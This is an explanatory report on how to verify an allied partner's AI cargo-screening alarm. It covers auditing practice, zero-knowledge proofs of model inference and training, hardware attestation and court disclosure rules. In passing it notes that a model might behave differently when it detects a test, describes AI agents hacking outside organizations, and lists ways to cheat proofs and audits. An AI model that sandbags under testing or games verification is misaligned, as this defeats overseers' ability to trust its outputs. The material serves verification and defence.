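Bank supervisors have much more experience than AI inspectors in examining models whose owners benefit from a particular answer. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates help determine how much capital they must hold. A bank that underestimates its risks can hold less capital and earn more on it. National supervisors had already approved these models when the ECB decided to re-examine them.

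In its Targeted Review of Internal Models, the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Its teams found more than 5,800 shortcomings, including poor data and weak methods for estimating how often borrowers default and how much the bank then loses. The corrections added about 12%, or €275 billion, to the risk-weighted assets involved, a measure that counts riskier loans more heavily. The ECB nevertheless concluded in 2021 that the banks could keep using their models, in some cases with limits.

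Investigations of models that had already passed one official review produced an average of 29 findings each. This suggests that a relying party shouldn't put too much weight on the fact that a partner's system passed inspection. It should ask what the inspectors found and what the partner changed. A report with no findings would be a reason to question how thorough the inspection was.

The comparison has limits. Many bank models are statistical formulas that a specialist can follow, and supervisors can compare their predictions with outcomes because borrowers eventually repay or default. But most of the ships that the partner's software clears may never have their containers opened, so inspectors may be unable to check those decisions the same way. The ECB also had a legal right to enter the banks and demand their data, while the coalition member's inspector can stay only as long as the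 partner allows.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An inspector whose next contract depends on the partner has a reason to be lenient. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change helped most, but it is strong evidence against letting the audited party hire its own auditor on the usual terms.

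Preventing the partner from choosing its inspector may matter more than preventing it from paying the inspector. Banks pay annual fees for ECB supervision, but they can't pick a more lenient supervisor. In the freighter case, the partner and the coalition member could agree on a list of acceptable inspectors, draw one at random for each case, and pay for the inspection from a shared fund.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay never to depend on their findings, lead auditors to have no direct shareholdings, and people who move between auditors and AI companies to observe waiting periods. From AAL-3 upward, they want someone other than the company to pay for the audit. They also warn against auditors who depend heavily on one client. Other professions often worry when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and auditors may find it hard to stay below that level when so few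 companies build the most advanced models. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, and some of those organizations could gain business from its proposals, though that doesn't make the safeguards less sensible.

An inspection can lose its value if the inspected party controls what is published. Brundage and colleagues note that developers strongly influence when outside assessments happen, what they cover and whether anyone gets to read them. They accept that a company may correct factual errors and that the public may see only a redacted version. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do. In the coalition example, the partner could commission three inspections and forward only the most favorable one, so the coalition member needs to hear directly from the inspector, including about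 anything the partner refused to show. It doesn't need the full report on the partner's software.

Laws are beginning to take some of these choices away from developers. Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says the audits will start in 2028. In the EU, the Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026). The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also allows the office to appoint independent experts and ask for source code.

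The AI Office has begun to use these powers. After AI agents hacked outside organizations, it judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Legal experts disagree about whether the law covers those incidents. Martino Lena argues that access alone won't be enough, because developers still decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose those decisions. The partner makes a similar decision when it sets the score at which its software raises an alarm.

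Neither law would give an inspector access to the partner's operations room. The Illinois audits are for developers, and the AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The AI Office might be able to examine a commercial model that the partner built its cargo software on, but the coalition member would still need the partner's consent to learn what its analysts did with the freighter's manifest.

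## Proving what was run without revealing it

The partner may refuse an inspector because inspectors learn secrets. Nuclear arms control has a harder version of this problem, since inspectors must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how its owner built it. Researchers there have borrowed zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These proofs can now also show which AI model answered a question.

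### Information barriers and trusted templates

American and Russian treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easy to count. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that the treaty never limited stored or tactical warheads. A treaty on dismantling warheads would require inspectors to check that each one is real, because a country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

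Inspectors could check a warhead against a list of agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that an owner who knows the thresholds knows which fakes will pass. Inspectors are harder to fool if they compare the warhead with a template, a set of measurements from a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. They might pick the reference warhead from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

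Both methods involve measurements that would reveal the design. The traditional solution is an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurements but shows only a green or red light. The owner worries that the machine will leak the design, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green. The inspector's worry is hard to remove because the machine usually stays with the owner between inspections.

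Satisfying both sides has proved hard even with very simple measurements. An American system called TRIS identifies warhead parts from only 16 numbers, which count the gamma rays in different energy ranges. But *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reported that inspectors had never managed to authenticate an information barrier, that is, to satisfy themselves that it worked as described. The United States had once approved a barrier for measuring a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to check the barrier.

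Some researchers have responded by building machines that are easier to check. Glaser and colleagues store the template on a punched card and publish a hash commitment to it, so the owner can't swap the card later. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 carry the sensitive signal. The machine distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium by counting neutrons in two agreed time windows. They leave open how to check the detector and cabling, and how to stop someone from swapping a part during shipping.

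### The zero-knowledge method

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret measurements at all. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags that hold the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both buckets to check that the totals match.

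If the totals are equal, Bob can be fairly confident that the bags held equal numbers. He still doesn't know how many they held, because he never saw what was in the buckets beforehand. If the bags were unequal, Alice could have prepared one pair of buckets to make up the difference, but she would avoid detection only if Bob happened to leave that pair until last, a one in ten chance.

The full version for warheads appeared in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It replaces the marbles with bubbles that neutrons leave in a detector:

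1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, and the owner presents another item and claims that it is identical.
2. The owner privately prepares two sets of detectors. Each already contains the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles, for example, the owner preloads 800.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which item.
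4. A neutron beam passes through each item and adds its image to the preloaded detectors.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the items match, every detector shows about 1,200, the same as if there had been nothing in the beam.

If every value in the image is 1,200, the inspector learns only that the items match. An owner with a fake could preload one set with the fake's negative, but half the time the inspector would use that set with the genuine warhead and see a mismatch. The chance of this cheating going undetected for five rounds is 1 in 32. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A mismatch can also expose part of the design, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

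Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with steel and aluminum cubes in place of warheads. A matching arrangement produced the expected flat image. The test easily detected three fakes, made by swapping cubes around, adding one or removing one. A fourth, with aluminum in place of one steel cube, was harder to detect and would probably need repeated tests.

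They also calculated how well an owner could do with many fakes. Suppose there are ten items, including the reference warhead, and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The owner's best strategy is to present nine fakes with nine matching negatives. The inspector assigns the one honest set to the reference warhead a tenth of the time, so the chance of escape in one round is:

1/10 + 9/10 × 10% = 19%

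These tests show only that the items match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) leaves open how to establish that a template is authentic, because the answer depends on classified knowledge of who has handled a country's warheads. Similarly, an AI proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without showing that the model is any good.

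### How a neural network becomes a provable statement

For the freighter, the partner would publish a hash commitment to the software's weights, the numbers learned in training. It would then run the software and prove that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce the reported answer for this manifest. The coalition member could check the proof without seeing the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to do this for many kinds of small models. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between the two sides. Their software converts a model into a long list of additions and multiplications, which proof systems can handle. It must also round the model's decimals because these systems work with whole numbers.

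Consider a single artificial neuron with inputs 3 and 2 and hidden weights a and b. It computes s = 3a + 2b, and many networks then replace a negative result with zero. "Replace a negative with zero" isn't an addition or a multiplication, but the partner can express it as three conditions on the output y:

y × (y − s) = 0, y ≥ 0, y − s ≥ 0

The first condition means that y is either 0 or s, and the other two rule out the smaller value. For more complicated functions, the partner proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table. A large model requires billions of such conditions.

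Checking every intermediate number one by one would take longer than running the model. Instead, the partner encodes the numbers in polynomials, commits to those polynomials, and reveals their values at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker picks at random from 2¹²⁴ points, a false polynomial has less than a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing.

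The random points serve the same purpose as the inspector's choice of detectors. The partner can generate them itself by hashing its commitments, because it can't predict the hash before it has fixed the numbers. The proof is then a file that anyone, including a court, can check later.

Small mistakes in writing the conditions can let false answers through. The arithmetic in these systems wraps around at a large prime number, much as 11 + 3 makes 2 on a clock. Solberg (2026) warns in *Sable* that a condition can hold after wrapping even though the ordinary sum is wrong, so a dishonest partner could change the computation and still pass. The Sable system therefore limits every quantity so that it can't wrap.

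South and colleagues suggest that a provider "predict, then prove". The partner could send its alarm about the freighter immediately and the proof some minutes later, before anyone boards. The recipient could also ask for proofs of only some answers. A partner that had to prove a random 2% of its answers would have an 87% chance of being caught if it used the wrong model 100 times, but only a 2% chance if it did so once. A coalition member worried about one freighter should therefore ask for a proof of the answer about that freighter. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to audits on demand, and that sampling takes far less computation for a constant stream of answers.

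### Proving how the partner trained the model

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to training. In its system, ZKAUDIT, the owner commits to the training data and the finished weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then request any agreed calculation on the data or weights, such as a check for whether a certain photograph was in the training set. The owner returns the result with a proof and reveals nothing else about the data or weights.

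This would help with the coalition member's test on 149 clean ships. After the test, the member could ask whether any of the 149 manifests had been in the training data.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could audit a recommender system for as little as $10 and an image classifier for $108, and each proof took about 10 milliseconds to check. The models they tested were tiny by today's standards. The method also reveals the model's general structure and doesn't detect poisoned training data (data altered to make the model misbehave).

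Proofs are much harder to produce for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a newer method on models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). At that size, producing the proof for a challenge of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. Training a language model usually involves trillions of tokens, so a proof of an entire training run is still a long way off.

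### The largest language models proved so far

Proofs of single answers have improved much faster. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove in under 15 minutes that a model with up to 13 billion parameters had produced a given answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works with a model about 30 times as large.

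| System | Model and parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The zkLLM measurements come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures from Solberg's comparison. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things and because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token.

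Checking zkLLM's proof took 2.4 seconds, and checking Sable's proofs took 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. Producing a proof takes Sable 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Overheads this large would be too expensive for a company that answers millions of questions an hour. But a government deciding whether to board a ship could easily afford a 4,096-token proof, which Solberg estimates would cost 6.4 cents.

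Proofs that don't hide the weights are of little use to a partner that wants to keep its weights secret. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for models that anyone can download. FlashProve hides the weights. Its designers have also used the proof checker Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and reveals nothing it shouldn't. The software that implements the protocol has only had ordinary testing, so a bug could still break it.

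The systems also differ in how much of an answer they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token. That may be enough for a question like "Does this manifest list any controlled goods?", where the first token could be "yes". But a longer answer might continue "but all of them are common tractor parts". FlashProve would accept the answer even if the partner cut it off before that caveat, whereas Sable proves where the model stopped.

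Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the partner could rerun the model until it produces an alarm. Sable can also prevent this, by deriving those choices from a number that the recipient supplies. The partner can then prove only one answer for a given question and manifest. It could still try several wordings of the question, so the recipient should choose the wording too.

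Sable and FlashProve both prove the answers of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. This avoids a problem with ordinary AI chips, which round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. These differences can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original 86% of the time. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, whole-number versions of two related models scored within about two percentage points of the originals.

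A partner that measured its 2% false-alarm rate on the original software therefore has to measure the rate again on the version it can prove. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to remove this step by proving answers from models as companies run them. So far that takes 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes less computation but gives weaker assurance. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. The method is a spot check, and it discloses some of the weights.

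### Hardware attestation

The partner could instead use hardware attestation, in which a protected chip signs a statement about the software it ran, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The statement typically contains a hash of the program the chip loaded and a fresh random number from the recipient, which prevents the partner from reusing an old statement. The manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

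The chip has no built-in support for manifests, so the program would have to hash the model's weights, the question and the manifest, run the model, and attach those hashes to the answer. The coalition member, or someone it trusts, has to read that program beforehand. Otherwise the signature proves only that an unknown program ran. While the program is running, the chip encrypts or blocks off the program's memory so that the owner of the computer can't read or change it.

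Attestation adds little overhead to running the model, and it is available now. But the coalition member has to trust the manufacturer, which could certify a false key or build in a backdoor. If the manufacturer is in the partner's country, the partner's government might be able to order it to do either. Someone also has to guard the computer. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the security claims for the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, exclude sophisticated physical attacks.

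Researchers have defeated the protections on some chips, and makers including Intel and AMD have replied that these protections aren't designed to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, which has little reason to attack its own machines. But the partner has the chip in its own building and may want the freighter stopped badly enough to tamper with the chip.

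Attestation is therefore good evidence against careless mistakes, such as using a general chatbot while the tested software was down. It is much weaker evidence that a determined government did not cheat. It would be stronger if the computer were in a neutral country, or in a sealed room that both sides guarded.

Protected chips may be more useful for testing the software than for proving one answer. The partner wants to hide its model, and the coalition member wants to hide its test ships so that it can use them again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a protected environment that can run only code both sides have approved. It takes in the model and the test cases and releases only the score. In a 2024 pilot, the nonprofit OpenMined tried a version of this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI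 Security Institute). The pilot showed that the procedure could work, but it used a small public model as a stand-in, so no valuable secrets were at risk.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that the named model gave the reported answer to a particular manifest, and that manifest could still be forged. The partner could also keep the question secret and prove that its software answered "yes" when it had asked only whether the cargo could conceivably have a military use.

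In the earlier case where an informant raised the prior to 10%, d was 5% and the probability of prohibited cargo was 59%. Suppose that three of those five percentage points come from problems a proof would prevent, such as an invented answer or repeated runs, and the other two from a possible forgery. A perfect proof would reduce d to 2% and raise the probability to 72%, still below the 75% needed for boarding. Reaching 75% would require d below about 1.4%. The coalition member might reach 75% faster by asking the loading port for its own copy of the manifest.

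A proof also doesn't make the model accurate. The partner could prove its score on a set of test ships, which is better than just stating it, but such a proof can still mislead. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) obtained a valid cryptographic certificate that a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data, though it was right less than 30% of the time on fresh cases of the same kind.

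The cryptography in that experiment worked as intended, but it guaranteed only the score on one fixed set of cases. Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of security that requires a certificate to hold also for new cases drawn from the same source. They give a general template for audits and prove that it meets this definition.

The coalition member can protect itself in a similar way by having the partner commit to the model before the member chooses the test ships. A model that gets 30% of new cases right would get ten in a row right about six times in a million. The result applies only to ships like those tested.

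Proofs help most by linking a good test to the answer that matters. After testing from outside, the coalition member still couldn't rule out that the partner had used a different model for the freighter. It can rule this out if the partner proves that both the test answers and the freighter's alarm came from the model it committed to. Even then, the model could behave differently when it detects a test.

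### Proposals for verifying agreements on AI

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI development face the same problem on a much larger scale. Each would want to know what the others' data centers are doing without handing over its own models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six largely independent ways of checking. It focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. The last column of the table lists what each method could do for the freighter.

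| Method | How it would work | State of development | Use for the freighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Some are common, but not secure enough against states | Could identify the model |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Research | Almost none if the software runs on a few chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Research | None, because one run uses too little power |
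| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Could start soon | Could reveal forged inputs or withheld runs |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon | Same, if staff tell the truth |
| National intelligence | Each country gathers its own evidence | In use for other treaties | Could check the cargo itself |

The technical methods are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a country could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until they have been researched and tested much more. For example, nobody can yet reliably confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. The same difficulty led Kowitt and colleagues to build their warhead detector from 500 large parts. The highest AI Assurance Level also depends on hardware checks of this kind.

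Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of work. They are more hopeful about a secure processor that would sit next to an existing AI chip in a tamper-proof case and check its work. In late 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. They also point out that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who can walk into a data center and count the chips don't need chips that can prove their own location.

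Both reports came out before FlashProve and Sable, which have made cryptographic proofs look much more practical for single answers. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could eventually help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But a proof that one computation happened doesn't show that no others did. Comparing the declared work with the chips' total capacity could expose a large hidden project, but not four more runs of the freighter's manifest, which could fit on a single unmonitored computer.

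Both reports consider having a trusted group of computers repeat part of the declared work, which is one of the simplest ideas in these proposals and may be the most useful for the freighter. A single server in a jointly guarded room could hold the partner's software, run the manifest through it again with a question both sides had agreed on, and release only the answer. The two governments would have to make the software's results repeatable, agree on how to protect and later erase the weights, and build the room before the ship sails.

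## Using the conclusion against someone who must be able to answer it

A good enough proof might satisfy the coalition member that the partner's software did flag the freighter. Months later, a prosecutor offers the same assessment in court, and the freighter's owner asks to see what the software read. The partner refuses because it trusts the owner less than anyone else involved. Courts have faced this problem for years with undisclosed police methods, foreign intelligence and proprietary software, and they still disagree about how much a defendant must be able to see.

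### Why accuracy is not enough

A state that takes away someone's liberty, credit or benefits owes that person reasons they can dispute. Letting people dispute the evidence also makes verdicts more accurate, because the accused often knows things that nobody else does. For example, the owner of a shipment of tractor parts may have the sales contract, or notice that the handwriting on the manifest isn't their clerk's.

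Suppose the evidence as a whole puts the odds of guilt at 10 to 1, so that of 110 owners in this position, 100 are guilty and 10 are innocent. The court tells each owner what the evidence is. Say that 80% of the innocent owners can then clear themselves, and 2% of the guilty ones talk their way out. A challenge that fails is now evidence of guilt:

likelihood ratio = (1 − share of guilty who succeed) / (1 − share of innocent who succeed) = 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9

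The odds rise to 49 to 1. The court convicts 98 guilty people and 2 innocent ones, instead of 100 and 10.

If the owners learn only that an AI accused them, guilty and innocent owners alike can do little except deny it. Almost none of them succeed in rebutting the accusation, so the ratio is close to 1 and the court can't use their denials to tell who is guilty.

The 80% figure is invented, and the real one would often be lower. A shipowner who carries other people's sealed containers may know no more about their contents than the court does.

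### EncroChat and the EU Court of Justice

EncroChat sold phones that encrypted messages, and many of its customers were drug traffickers. French police copied data from its server in 2018 and 2019, and a joint team with Dutch experts used the data to write a Trojan. In spring 2020 the police sent it to the phones disguised as an update. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024), it affected 32,477 of the 66,134 users.

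France kept secret how its police captured the EncroChat messages. Lassalle and Lannier (2026), in *EncroChat*, explain that when French investigators use secret means of decryption, the head of the technical service must sign a certificate of the results' "sincerity". The certificate is the only assurance French law provides that nobody has left out or altered messages. In 2023 France's highest criminal court read parts of the file that the defense could not see and concluded that the police had captured the messages unencrypted, so the certificate rule did not apply.

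Prosecutors in other EU countries obtained the messages through European Investigation Orders, formal requests for evidence from one member state to another. A Berlin court doubted that this was lawful and referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in April 2024 (case C-670/22).

The Court of Justice held that an authority requesting evidence that France already has may not review whether France collected it properly. EU countries must presume that the others respect fundamental rights unless someone shows otherwise. Secrecy about the collection method doesn't prevent the request, even if it makes the data's integrity impossible to verify at that stage, provided that the later trial is fair. But the trial court must exclude evidence if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

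Under this ruling, a German judge has to trust that the French police followed French law, but not that the messages are complete and unaltered. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024) note that the ruling leaves the debate about integrity to the court that hears the case. The ruling gives that court little guidance. eucrim's *ECJ ruled in EncroChat case* points out that the judges didn't specify which data the defense may check, or what "effective comment" means in practice.

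### How other courts have applied the ruling

Some courts have excluded such evidence. The Berlin court did so after getting its answer, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*. In January 2026, a judge in Imperia, Italy, excluded EncroChat messages because they had been filtered and nobody could analyze them further without the original data. The same month, a court in València held that defendants should have had the raw data from Sky ECC, a similar network that French police had also penetrated. Both rulings appear in *Gert Raal & Margus Reudolph v. Estonia* (2026), a brief by the criminal lawyers' association ECBA and the campaign group Fair Trials.

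Germany's highest courts have ruled the other way, even in a case involving more secrecy than EncroChat. The FBI secretly created ANOM, a brand of encrypted phones, and read every message. It routed copies through a server in an EU country that it won't name, under unpublished court orders. *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?* describes how the US Justice Department let German prosecutors use the messages but refused to supply witnesses or authenticate documents. Both the Federal Court of Justice and the Federal Constitutional Court approved the evidence in 2025. They presumed that foreign authorities had acted lawfully, and the Constitutional Court added that the defendant could still dispute the messages' authenticity in Germany. It is hard to see how he could have done that when the people who knew how the FBI had processed the messages wouldn't testify.

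Another dispute is about where a defendant can challenge the hacking itself. On 9 October 2026 a court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded all the Sky ECC messages in a mafia case because the defendants could not get a court in Italy or France to review how France had gathered them. Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), an account by defense lawyers, reports that every charge resting only on the messages ended in acquittal. France had refused a request to preserve its file on the grounds that the parties to the French case could consult it, but the Italian defendants weren't parties to that case. The judgment is not final, and Italy's highest court has taken a narrower view of what Italian judges may review.

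The EU Court of Justice is now considering the same problem in case C-625/25. Its judges often follow the ruling an Advocate General proposes, and in this case Advocate General Andrea Biondi has concluded that people prosecuted elsewhere must in principle be able to challenge the interception in France. According to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026), he doesn't think evidence must automatically be excluded when they can't challenge the interception, and it is not yet known whether defense lawyers would get technical information about the hack.

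Even a single ruling can be hard to classify, because different descriptions of it can both be true. In October 2026, Austria's Constitutional Court decided when Austrian courts may use foreign chat logs. A defense lawyer's press release, APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), presents the ruling as a new requirement to check for violations of fundamental rights. heise online's *Österreich* (2026) reports it as permission to use evidence that Austrian police could not legally have gathered themselves.

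The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, has not settled the matter either. In 2024 it rejected a complaint against France from two people prosecuted in Britain, because they hadn't first tried the French courts. *Silgir v. Germany* (2025) concerns a man sentenced to twelve and a half years mainly on the evidence of EncroChat messages. The court has asked Germany whether he could examine the authenticity and quality of the data.

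The exclusions so far come mostly from lower courts, and the reasons differ. The court in Catanzaro was concerned that there was no way to review the police operation, which would have mattered even if every message was accurate. The rulings from Imperia and València are more relevant to AI because they concern whether the defense could test the reliability of the prosecution's evidence.

### What carries over to an AI assessment

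The EncroChat interception tool copied messages that people had written, so the main risks were missing messages, altered messages, and messages attributed to the wrong person. The partner's AI software draws a conclusion, which can be wrong even if every document it read is genuine and complete. The owner therefore has more need to test it. Testing is also easier, because the partner can run the manifest through the software again, while nobody can repeat the 2020 interception.

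The owner would still face a difficulty that ECBA and Fair Trials describe in the phone cases. Courts often want concrete signs of error before they order more disclosure, but the defense needs that disclosure to find them. The two organizations argue for defendants and don't count how often this happens, but their reasoning is sound. A court shouldn't ask the owner to show that the software misread a manifest the owner has never seen.

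The EU court's exclusion rule also depends on how much the evidence influences the verdict. If the partner's alarm leads to a port inspection and officers find centrifuge parts, the prosecutor can rely on the parts. The owner can examine them and dispute what they are without needing to test the software. If the freighter unloaded before anyone inspected it, the prosecutor's case may rest mostly on the partner's assessment.

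### ByLock and MH17

Turkish courts convicted thousands of people largely because intelligence data showed them using ByLock, a messaging app. The courts treated use of the app as near-conclusive proof of membership in the movement led by Fethullah Gülen, which Turkey blames for the 2016 coup attempt. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, was sentenced to six years and three months.

In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found Yalçınkaya's trial unfair. He had reports about his alleged use of the ByLock app but not the underlying data. The judges accepted that a state may have good reasons to withhold such data, but objected that the Turkish courts never explained why they had withheld it or properly answered his request for an independent examination. The judges also found a violation because the Turkish courts had almost automatically treated use of the app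 as proof of belonging to a terrorist organization. The freighter's owner could similarly accept that the manifest lists controlled parts and still deny knowing about them.

The ByLock data contained serious errors. Lawyers and forensic experts for the accused found that hidden code in unrelated apps, including a music player, had connected phones to ByLock's server without their users' knowledge. Turkey had already jailed people because of these connections when Ankara's chief prosecutor announced in December 2017 that the code had affected 11,480 phone numbers.

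In the MH17 trial, the secret material came from a foreign government, as it would for the freighter. A missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The United States told Dutch investigators that its satellites had located the launch, but it would not release the images. A Dutch counterterrorism prosecutor saw the classified material and vouched for the American statement. That confirmation is useful, but a prosecutor is not neutral, and the defense could not ask how precise the location was or what else might explain the signal.

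When the prosecution asked again during the trial, the United States still refused. But the Hague District Court had other evidence about the launch site, including intercepted calls, photographs, videos and witness statements. In November 2022 it convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth, the only one with lawyers in court. Because the prosecution had so much material that the defense could examine, the case didn't depend on the images. A prosecutor with only the freighter assessment would have no such material.

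### Ways to disclose part of a secret

Courts have several options between giving the owner everything and giving the owner nothing.

| Method | Who sees the secret material | What the defense can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review under a protective order | The defense's expert, who may not pass it on | Programming errors; steps that nobody documented | Mistakes a model learned in training |
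| Security-cleared advocate | A lawyer approved to see state secrets | Contradictions; weak sources; omitted caveats | Innocent explanations that only the accused knows |
| Summary | Nobody on the defense side, but the accused reads the summary | Errors in the facts it mentions | Anything its writer left out |
| Disclosure to the judge alone | The judge | Almost nothing | Anything the judge doesn't think to question |

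*State v. Pickett* (2021) is the best-known American ruling on code review. New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use a result from the DNA software TrueAllele in a murder case against Corey Pickett. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defense expert read the code under strict conditions, including $1 million in liability for a leak. The company also argued that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The appeals court granted the defense access to the code under a protective order, so that it could challenge the software's reliability before the trial judge decided whether to admit the result.

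An expert can find something important without reading every line of code. In a 2016 New York case, a defense expert reviewed the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, the city laboratory's DNA program, and found a function that discarded data at some genetic locations. The laboratory had not described this function when it presented its validation work. Someone who saw only the error rates would not have known to look for the function.

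New Jersey's appeals court extended this reasoning to face recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). The state's police got their match from the New York Police Department, which ran the search on its own system. The court ordered prosecutors to provide information about the software, its error rates and the analyst, even though another agency held much of it. A prosecutor who offers the freighter assessment as evidence should expect similar demands and should find out, before filing charges, whether the partner will meet them.

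Code review would help the owner less than it helps defendants in DNA cases, because a neural network can make mistakes even if its code has no errors. The owner's expert would learn more from an hour of testing the software. For example, the expert could replace the handwritten manifest with a typed copy, or change one ambiguous part number, and see whether the alarm disappears. The court could allow this in a guarded room without giving the expert a copy of the model.

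Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration, terrorism and civil cases, but not to decide guilt in criminal trials. A special advocate can read secret evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing. But after reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss it with the person concerned without permission. Suppose an intercepted message refers to "the machines for Tomas". The advocate might suspect a code and be unable to ask the person concerned, who would know that Tomas repairs tractors. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

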